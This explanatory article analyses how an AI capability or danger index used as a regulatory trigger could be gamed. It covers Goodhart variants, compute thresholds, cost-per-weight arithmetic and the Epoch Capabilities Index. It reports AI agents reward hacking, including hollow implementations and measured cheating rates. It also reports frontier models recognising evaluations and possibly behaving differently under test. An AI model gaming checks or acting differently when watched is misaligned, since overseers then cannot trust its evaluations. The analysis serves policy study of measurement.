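# How AI Warning Indices Could Be Gamed Once They Trigger Regulation

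## What is an AI warning index, and how could it trigger regulation?

An AI warning index is a single number, calculated from several measurements of AI systems, that people read as a sign of how dangerous those systems are becoming. An air-quality index similarly combines readings for several pollutants into one figure that a city can publish and act on. A warning index appeals to lawmakers because they can write a rule that imposes some duty once the index passes a set value.

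Suppose a regulator tests every new AI model in software engineering, biology and breaking into computer networks, and marks each test from 0 to 100. The three results are the components of the index. Each component has a weight, which sets how much it counts toward the total. Here the weights are 0.5 for software, 0.3 for biology and 0.2 for network intrusion. Multiplying each result by its weight and adding up gives the composite index, a single score calculated from several separate measurements. A model with marks of 70, 60 and 40 scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 61. If the law requires an outside safety review before release for any model scoring 65 or more, this model does not need one. Such a law is a regulatory trigger, a rule under which a measured value brings a legal duty, limit or review into force.

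| Component | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.5 | 70 | 62 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 60 | 40 |
| Network intrusion | 0.2 | 40 | 90 |
| **Index** | | **61** | **61** |

Model B has the same total score as Model A, but its network intrusion score is more than double Model A's. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to unified scores because of cases like this, where a model improves sharply in one respect and gets worse in another while the total hides both changes. Officials still want a single number because a threshold has to be set on a definite measure.

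The nearest real counterpart is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, using statistical estimation instead of weights set by hand. The ECI measures capability, so using it as a warning index assumes that danger rises with general capability. That assumption is plausible on the whole but could fail badly for a model like B.

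### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once officials use it to control something. A central bank might notice that some measure of money moves with inflation, start setting policy by it, and find that the two no longer move together. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came two decades later. The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a related law about social statistics, that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law involves people who want the number to come out a certain way, while the pattern Goodhart described can collapse without them.

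*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind these sayings, using the case of a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only an imperfect measure of it.

The regressional variant comes from measurement error. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, selecting high scores also selects lucky ones. Suppose the true ability of AI models varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and test error has a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 25 points above average is then, on the best estimate, only 20 points above average in ability, even if nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

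How much harm it does depends on how the errors are distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes more extreme. They call the result benign when ability and error both follow bell curves and ability varies more than error. Ability then keeps rising with the score, but the correlation between the two falls towards zero among the models selected. With the figures above, that correlation is about 0.89 across all models and only about 0.56 among those scoring more than 22 points above average. A threshold set that high could still separate exceptional models from ordinary ones, but the scores would rank the exceptional ones poorly. Where very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores can consist mostly of error. In one case they constructed, the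 goal falls to its minimum as the score rises.

Extremal failures occur when scores move outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. A programmer who asks an AI agent to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, may get tests that run every line but check nothing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses this example, and also classes as extremal 2,243 recorded agent runs with hollow implementations, code that satisfied the automatic checker without doing the job. Because the change can be abrupt, *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones. A warning index is exposed to extremal failures because its designers calibrate it on existing models, while it is meant to judge stronger ones.

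In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer) may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training a chatbot to score well with that reward model then makes its answers longer but no better.

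The adversarial variant requires a second party that has its own aims and knows which measure the regulator watches. The standard AI example is an analogy with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. A developer could in principle build a model that behaves differently under evaluation, and a model might also do so without instruction. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial behaviour out of its results because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that its findings might break down once models became capable enough. That warning soon became more relevant. Issues in Science and Technology points to direct evidence that frontier models, the most capable of their time, can tell when they are being evaluated.

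This last variant is the main concern once an index triggers regulation, because the trigger gives developers the motive. Before the law, a developer had no particular reason to care whether our invented index read 61 or 66. After it, that five-point difference determines whether a release waits for a safety review. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which a regulator changes an agent's goal by tying it to the measure. They name it after the cobra effect, a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. From here on, gaming means changing a score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. A developer who games an index may well use the other three mechanisms, for example by seeking out the tests with the most noise.

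Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that aggregating several proxies for the same goal might weaken Goodhart effects, since averaging reduces random variation. Averaging doesn't cancel deliberate manipulation, though, because a developer who wants a lower total will push down every component it can. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial players for future work, so their analysis doesn't show that aggregation would protect a regulator from this kind of gaming.

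### The triggers that exist in December 2026

Current laws are mostly based on computation, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers have treated that number as a rough proxy for what the finished model can do.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as carrying systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, the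 kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, its reach in the European market, and its number of registered users.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in current law to a warning index. It lists criteria, including benchmarks, but gives no weights or formula for combining them, so the Commission makes a judgement rather than computing a score.

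California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets thresholds for both computation and revenue. According to National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those spent on later fine-tuning. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and the heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses much the same two thresholds, and a similar Illinois statute is due at the same time. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

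None of these laws uses a composite capability score, and no law in force elsewhere appears to. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes AI oversight as already full of unified scoring, which is a fair description of the ratings people use to compare products but not of legal triggers. Its own regulatory example is the AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories, and these are much coarser than scores. That an AI warning index with legal force would be gamed is therefore a prediction for now, and the evidence for it has to come from unregulated AI benchmarks and other regulated industries.

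### The proposal to regulate by capability score

The prediction matters because people are proposing such indices. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested tentative ways to pace development within the United States. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI.

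They offer four options, beginning with a temporary pause. Under the second, which involves the ECI, the government would control how companies divide their computing power. The ECI would not replace the 10^26-operation line or anything like it. A company might have to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose code and outputs it publishes, with limited exceptions. Those example figures would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including unpublished work on making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares.

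The government would meanwhile measure how capable frontier models were becoming, perhaps with a unified metric such as the ECI, and adjust the minimums in response. If scores rose too fast, it could raise the minimums, leaving less computing power for capability research. The index would then guide ongoing adjustments instead of triggering a rule at one fixed score. With a fixed threshold, only developers near it have much reason to care about a few points, but under an adjustable rule any change in the score could eventually affect how much computing power a company has left for capability research.

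Lifland and colleagues anticipated gaming. They recommend including some private benchmarks in the metric to make it harder to game, and letting third parties evaluate companies' internal models. Their other options rely less on capability scores. The third would cap the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research, but their best guess at a workable version would instead restrict companies to models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The fourth would have independent assessors estimate risk directly, with a legal limit such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. They think this would be the best regime if done well, but also the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk estimates are subjective.

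Compute shares are open to manipulation too. In November, Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, revisited the compute accounting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They concluded that basic company logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the slowdown itself would create pressure to get around them. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to around 6 percent. No comparable estimate exists for how far a determined developer could move an ECI score.

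### Gaming and drift

A trigger can also fail through drift, which occurs when ordinary technical progress, rather than gaming, changes the relation between a measure and the danger it stands for. Compute thresholds are the clearest case, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raised this as a flaw in SB 53, assuming that efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.5 × 10^25 in two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated a much faster gain of about sixfold a year, which would bring the figure below 3 × 10^24, under even the European threshold.

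Spending has the opposite effect. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that more models would cross SB 53's threshold as computing technology advanced and investment continued. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Efficiency gains have limited the computation that at least one leading developer needs to train frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to an OpenAI proposal to pace development by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. His response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user,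 relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, so it bears directly on California's definition.

This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because California's test for a developer is whether it has trained any model above the line. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks the company's largest models probably exceed it. But the law requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a "frontier model", and a model below the line doesn't count as one, however capable it is.

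Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models this way to avoid regulation, and cheaper training is worthwhile in itself. But from outside, a developer who economised to save money would look the same as one who economised to stay under the threshold, and the two cases need different remedies. If the cause is drift, a regulator can move the threshold. Moving it does less against gaming, because the developer will respond to the new threshold as it did to the old one. Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. After Anthropic's chief executive appealed for federal legislation, the former White House adviser David Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

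A capability index seems to solve this problem because it measures what a model can do, so it would still cover capable models as training became more efficient. California will soon have a chance to consider one, because its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, directs the department to consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

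An index does badly on the first two counts. A developer can plan its computation before training starts, while a capability score requires a model to test and takes many tests to produce. The comparison is closer on verification. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but they have estimated training compute poorly. For example, Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and cut the estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. The index's advantage in verification shrinks for models a company keeps in-house, because outsiders can test only what the developer gives them access to.

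## Which way would a developer want the score to move?

A developer could game an index by inflating its score or suppressing it. Which one benefits the developer depends on what the index measures and who acts on the result.

Developers have a commercial reason to want a high score on a capability index such as the ECI, because customers and investors compare models partly by benchmark scores. A regulatory trigger adds a conflicting reason to want a low score. As long as no law refers to the index, only the commercial reason exists, which is why the documented gaming of public AI benchmarks has mostly inflated scores.

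An index of bad behaviour has no such conflict. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on the company's safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and its three featured benchmarks are all marked "lower is better". Two of them measure how likely an attempt to get past a model's safeguards is to succeed, one for chemical weapons and the other for biological weapons. The third measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing the task. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

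OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

No customer wants a model to have a higher cheating rate. According to InternetUA, one of the tracker's aims is to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a model. A low score also brings good publicity. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered the results under a headline about how much less OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat. If a regulator set a maximum cheating rate, developers would have a legal reason as well as a commercial one to lower their scores. Gaming would then make models look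 safer than they are, and developers would have no commercial reason to push the scores up.

Developers can also lower the score honestly, by building agents that cheat less. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should make honest improvement more likely. But a developer could still concentrate on the kinds of task a tester is likely to choose and neglect the rest.

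### The multitask model

Economists have a standard model of this problem, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants an employee to do several things but may be able to measure only some of them. One example in the paper is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought it would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills in the tests.

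In the model, the employee chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task. These efforts cost the employee C(t) and are worth B(t) to the employer. The employer sees only a set of noisy measurements, whose average values μ(t) depend on the efforts, and pays a fixed sum plus each measurement multiplied by a rate. If α is the list of rates, the employee picks the efforts that maximise α·μ(t) − C(t).

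That expression does not include B(t), the thing the employer cares about, so valuable work that moves none of the paid measurements earns the employee nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case where the cost depends only on total effort, so that a higher rate for one task draws attention away from the others. They find that the case for rewarding any one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure, and that sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance pay.

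The model also allows for gaming in the strict sense, meaning activities that move a measurement without helping the employer, such as manipulating accounts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) described a larger scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. He advised that it is typically best to avoid such "high-powered" incentives. A regulatory trigger is about as high-powered as an incentive can be, since a one-point change in the score can decide whether a legal duty applies.

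*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI developer in the employee's place. A benchmark designer announces how much each test item counts, and the developer decides how much to spend on each kind of training. In experiments with a family of 4-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve half of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, was cheapest for a third, and pretraining for 14 percent. Haupt and colleagues infer that a plain average would steer developers towards items that fine-tuning can improve and away from those that need pretraining. The models are very small by current standards, so the proportions may be quite different for frontier models.

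In the equations, the developer always wants a higher score. Reversing that preference is easy, but lowering a score would then take as much effort as raising it by the same amount. This seems unlikely in practice, because raising a score honestly takes research and computation, and there is no reason lowering it should take as much.

The same reasoning applies one level down, with the AI model as the employee and its developer as the employer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a model that has limited effort to spread over many aspects of quality, only some of which an evaluation covers. Suppose there are two equally valuable aspects, the evaluation covers one, and the model responds half to the evaluation and half to what its developer wants. The covered aspect then has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with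 the square root of effort, the model puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered aspect instead of the ideal 50 percent. Compared with an even split, measured quality is 26 percent higher, unmeasured quality is 37 percent lower, and total quality is 5 percent lower.

Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind always occurs under their assumptions. But they assume that the evaluation influences the model at least somewhat beyond what its developer really wants, so the proof establishes less than it may seem to. The size of the distortion depends on how strong that influence is, which has to be measured. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because the tools interact. If every pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects to check and an agent with 20 has at least 210, so doubling the testing budget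 would be far from enough.

Some evidence comes from people who build AI systems for a score. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, and found that contestants put too much effort into mechanical work that raises the visible result and too little into the creative work that organisers value.

### Piling up below a threshold

A threshold makes some points on the scale worth far more than others. Take the invented law from earlier, which requires an outside safety review for any model scoring 65 or more. Suppose crossing that threshold costs a developer $50 million, and lowering a model's score costs $10 million per point in effort and lost sales. Lowering the score is then worthwhile for any model up to 5 points above the threshold.

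| Honest score | Cost of getting just below 65 | Cost of crossing | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | None | None | 62 |
| 66 | About $10 million | $50 million | Just below 65 |
| 69 | About $40 million | $50 million | Just below 65 |
| 72 | About $70 million | $50 million | 72 |

The width of the affected range is the cost of crossing the line divided by the cost of suppressing the score by one point. If crossing cost $200 million and suppression cost $10 million per point, developers would save money by suppressing the scores of models up to 20 points above the line. Stricter duties raise the cost of crossing and so widen the range, which is a problem for regulators because it gives developers a reason to hide more capable models.

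If there were one model at each whole score from 55 to 75, the law would lead developers to lower the five scores from 65 to 69 to just below 65, leaving none in that range. Measurement error would make this pattern less sharp. With a standard deviation of one point, a developer aiming just below the line would cross it by accident almost half the time. The best plan is to aim about 1.2 points lower, which still leaves a 12 percent chance of crossing, and suppression is then worthwhile only for models up to about 3 points above the line.

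Developers elsewhere on the scale would want a higher score. A company whose model scores 72 has to pay for the review anyway, so it has a commercial reason to turn that 72 into a 75. One whose model scores 58 would also like a higher score, as long as it stays under 65. Developers could therefore inflate some scores on a capability index with a trigger while suppressing others, and both practices could increase the number of scores just below 65.

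### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services produced a pile-up of this kind in the early 2000s. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system behind it, in which the Department of Health condensed about 50 kinds of target into a published star rating for each public health care organisation. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs.

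From 1996, ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service, had a target of reaching 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40 percent. The target became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70 percent.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, then examined the recorded response times and found that staff in a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally declines somewhat unevenly from minute to minute, with no spike at eight minutes. Some records did have a spike at exactly eight, which Bevan and Hood take as a strong sign that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

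Some of the improvement was real. The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had added no more than 6 percent to a trust's performance, much less than the overall gain. The target seems to have led to both faster ambulances and less honest record-keeping.

Bevan and Hood also found crowding at the other threshold, because trusts tried to reach 75 percent but not exceed it. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from rural to urban areas, where an ambulance can reach more patients in eight minutes. Hospitals had a similar target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours, and the distribution of waiting times peaked at four hours, though much less sharply.

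Ambulance services could game the response-time target without falsifying records, because any vehicle could stop the clock, including a motorbike sent to a patient who needed to go to hospital. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, this rule led to a hidden wait for one in four patients needing hospital treatment, because the first vehicle to arrive couldn't carry them.

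AI developers would have much the same incentive as ambulance trusts, but evidence of gaming would be harder to see. The trusts record large numbers of calls, so a spike stands out, while far fewer frontier models come out in a year. In the example above, a regulator would expect one model in the last point below the line. If only two of the five developers with a reason to suppress their scores did so, there would be three models there, but chance alone would produce three or more about 8 percent of the time. Three models would justify a closer look but would hardly support an accusation.

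Even a clear pile-up could be innocent, because a developer might stop training when its model gets close to the line. The score would then be accurate, and the law would have led the company to build a less capable model, which may be what legislators wanted. Telling this apart from suppression requires evidence about the model itself.

Instead of setting a fixed threshold, a regulator could adjust its demands to recent scores, as Lifland and colleagues proposed for computing power. This could create what Bevan and Hood call a ratchet effect. Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director exceeded the plan only slightly. An AI company that expected a jump in its score to bring tighter limits next year would have a similar reason to hold back. But if the limits applied equally to all companies, the one that held back would bear the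 lost sales alone while its competitors shared the benefit.

### Does market pressure cancel the pressure to suppress?

Lost sales are also a reason to doubt that developers would suppress their scores. AI companies compete fiercely on benchmark scores, so they would seem to have little reason to want to look worse.

The objection is strong when the regulator and buyers see the same score. The $10 million per point in the example already includes lost sales, but the true figure might be much larger. If each point cost $60 million in sales, suppression would be profitable only for models less than one point above the threshold, and test error would make even that a bad bet.

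Suppose $8 million of the $10 million cost per point is lost sales and $2 million is effort. If a developer can lower the regulator's score while customers still see the original, each point costs only $2 million. Suppression is then profitable for models up to 25 points above the line instead of 5. Market pressure protects the index only if the regulator and customers see the same model under the same test conditions.

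A developer often wouldn't lose customers over a low score, because it may use its best model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The internal version of a model can also differ from the public one. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning had warned that AI companies often run models internally without safeguards.

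The same model can score differently depending on how much computation it may use, which tools it has, and how much skill goes into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A company has a strong reason to do that work thoroughly for the results it advertises, and much less reason to help a regulator do it. The same model could then score, for example, 72 in the company's marketing and 64 in the official test.

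Customers also care about some parts of the index more than others. Someone buying a coding assistant will notice if it gets worse at software engineering, but probably not if its biology score falls. In the invented index, biology and network intrusion make up half the weight. So market pressure may be weakest on the components a safety regulator cares about most.

Deeper access for outsiders could close some of these gaps. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. With that access, evaluators could check whether the model behind an official score is the one that staff or customers use, and whether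 the company gets better results from it under other conditions. But the protection would come from inspection rather than from the market, and it would work for an index only if every developer near the threshold had to allow inspection.

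## How does an index's formula show where gaming is cheapest?

In the examples so far, lowering an index by one point had a single cost. In a composite index, that cost depends on which component the developer changes. Anyone who knows the formula and roughly what each component costs to change can work out the cheapest target. A regulator can do this before publishing the index to see where to expect gaming.

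### Weight per unit of cost

With the index I = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C, a model that scores 80 on A, 70 on B and 60 on C has an index of 40 + 21 + 12 = 73. If legal duties begin above 70, the developer has to lower the index by 3 points to avoid them.

Lowering a component by one point lowers the index by that component's weight, so the developer could lower A by 6 points, B by 10 or C by 15. Suppose each point costs $4 million on A, where customers would notice the drop, and $1 million on B or C.

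| Component | Weight | Cost per point | Points to remove | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $4 million | 6 | $24 million |
| B | 0.3 | $1 million | 10 | $10 million |
| C | 0.2 | $1 million | 15 | $15 million |

B is the cheapest target, although A has the most weight and needs the smallest change. If a component has weight w and costs c per point to lower, using it to lower the index by one point costs c/w. The developer therefore picks the component with the highest ratio w/c, which is 0.125 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Splitting the spending doesn't help, because a dollar spent on A or C lowers the index less than a dollar spent on B. The same rule applies to inflating the index, except that c is the cost of raising each component.

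A regulator who guarded only A, the component with the largest weight, would miss the cheaper way to game the index and underestimate how many models are affected. Lowering the index by one point costs $8 million through A and about $3.3 million through B. If avoiding the duties is worth $50 million, gaming A would be worthwhile for models up to about 6 points above the trigger, while gaming B would be worthwhile up to about 15 points above it.

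In practice, each further point taken off a score probably costs more, because a large drop on one test looks odd. If each component's cost grew with the square of the drop, in the same 4:1:1 proportions, the cheapest plan would take about 2 points off A, 4.7 off B and 3.1 off C. B would still fall the most, but no component would fall far, which would make the gaming harder to spot.

The regulator could respond by changing the weights. If costs are constant, weights proportional to those costs give the best protection, which here means two thirds for A and a sixth each for B and C. Lowering the index by one point then costs $6 million through any component. But these weights reflect how hard a test is to game, not how much danger it measures. If biology scores were cheap to suppress, biology would get little weight. The regulator would also need to know the costs, which developers have a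 strong incentive to misreport. It could instead keep the weights secret, though developers may be able to work them out.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Some indices use a weighted geometric mean, which raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For the same model this gives 80^0.5 × 70^0.3 × 60^0.2, or about 72.6, almost the same as the weighted average of 73. The two scores differ more when one component is far below the others, as the next table shows for falling values of B.

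| Score on B | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 73 | 72.6 |
| 35 | 62.5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 55 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 52.3 | 20.3 |
| 0 | 52 | 0 |

The geometric mean resists inflation because a weak component is hard to offset. If a developer's model truly scores 10 on B, inflating both A and C to 100 would lift the weighted average from 55 to 73, but the geometric mean only from 40.5 to about 50. The developer would do much better to inflate B, since going from 10 to 20 adds about 9 points to the geometric mean, compared with 3 to the average. The geometric mean's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to game the test of the weakest ability.

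For a danger index with a trigger, this property works against the regulator. Lowering the geometric mean to 70 takes only a 7.9-point drop in B, which costs $7.9 million instead of $10 million. The difference grows for models further above the line. With a trigger at 50, the weighted average can't fall far enough, because it stays at 52 or above however low B goes, but the geometric mean reaches 50 once B falls to about 20. Each point removed from B also makes the next point lower the geometric mean by more, so suppression gets steadily cheaper.

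A formula that resists suppression would depend mostly on the strongest component. In the extreme version, the index is the highest component score. This model's index would then be 80, and getting it down to 70 would mean lowering A by 10 points. That would cost $40 million, four times as much as under the weighted average. The drawback is that one faulty or unusually easy test could cause a false alarm by setting off the trigger on its own.

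### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI has no table of weights, but some benchmarks still influence it more than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This was about a fifth of the possible total, because most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then assumes that the model's score on the benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

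score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

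A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. It infers a model's ability from which benchmarks the model does well on, and a benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues used a least-squares fit, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. If a model with an ECI of 150 had taken only ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and the difficulties and slopes were held fixed, a drop of 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI would lower its estimated ability by about 1.9 points. The same drop on WeirdML would lower it by about 0.8. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates nearby abilities more sharply and has more influence on the estimate. If the model had taken ten benchmarks like ARC-AGI, the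 same drop on one of them would lower the estimate by only about 0.2.

For small changes, a benchmark's influence on the least-squares fit is roughly proportional to α × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score as a fraction. The influence is largest at an expected score of 50 percent and almost vanishes near 0 and 100. At an expected score of 98 percent, ARC-AGI would have about a tenth of the influence it has at 72 percent.

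Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The new fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. It assumes less scatter near 0 and 100 percent, so an out-of-place score there carries more weight than in the original fit.

The cost-per-weight rule still applies, with a benchmark's influence in place of its weight. If a regulator used the ECI as a trigger, the greatest gaming risk would come from steep, low-noise benchmarks on which developers could cheaply change their scores. The regulator would need to update its list of these benchmarks regularly, because influence depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A test that separates today's best models may do a poor job of separating next year's.

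Administrative decisions can also change the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Whoever decides what counts as a single benchmark therefore also sets weights, perhaps unintentionally.

Under joint estimation, if one developer suppresses its score on a benchmark, this mostly lowers its model's estimated ability. If all developers did so, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would rise, and their models' estimated abilities would fall by less. Scores from older models would limit this effect by holding the estimated difficulty down.

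### The choice of tests

The method can place models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, which is very useful for tracking progress over several years. But once a regulatory trigger depends on the score, choosing different benchmarks becomes a way to change a model's score without changing any of its answers.

Anthropic's models illustrate how the choice of tests can affect a score. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would suggest, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, and for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was within one point. A set of tests heavy in mathematics would still tend to give a Claude model a lower score than one heavy in software, even if no results were falsified.

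Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the results they report to make a model look better. To counter this, it runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards. A developer whose scores could trigger regulation might do the opposite and report only its weakest results, or none. Independent testing should help in both cases, as long as the testers can access the model.

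The eligibility rule is another weak point. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. This sensibly avoids unreliable estimates, but a model that scored above 90 percent on nearly everything would have no ECI until someone built harder tests, even though such a model is the most important kind for a warning index to cover.

Some scores are also less precise than others. In a late-2025 set of Epoch AI scores, two models had almost the same ECI, 145.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 145.3 for Qwen3-Max. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 4.5 points wide and ended at 146.9, while the range for Qwen3-Max was 13 points wide and ended at 152.5. A law with a trigger at 150 would have to state whether the score itself or one end of its range counts. If the lower end had to pass 150, developers would benefit from sparse testing, because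 fewer results usually mean a wider range. If the upper end counted, they would have a reason to want more tests.

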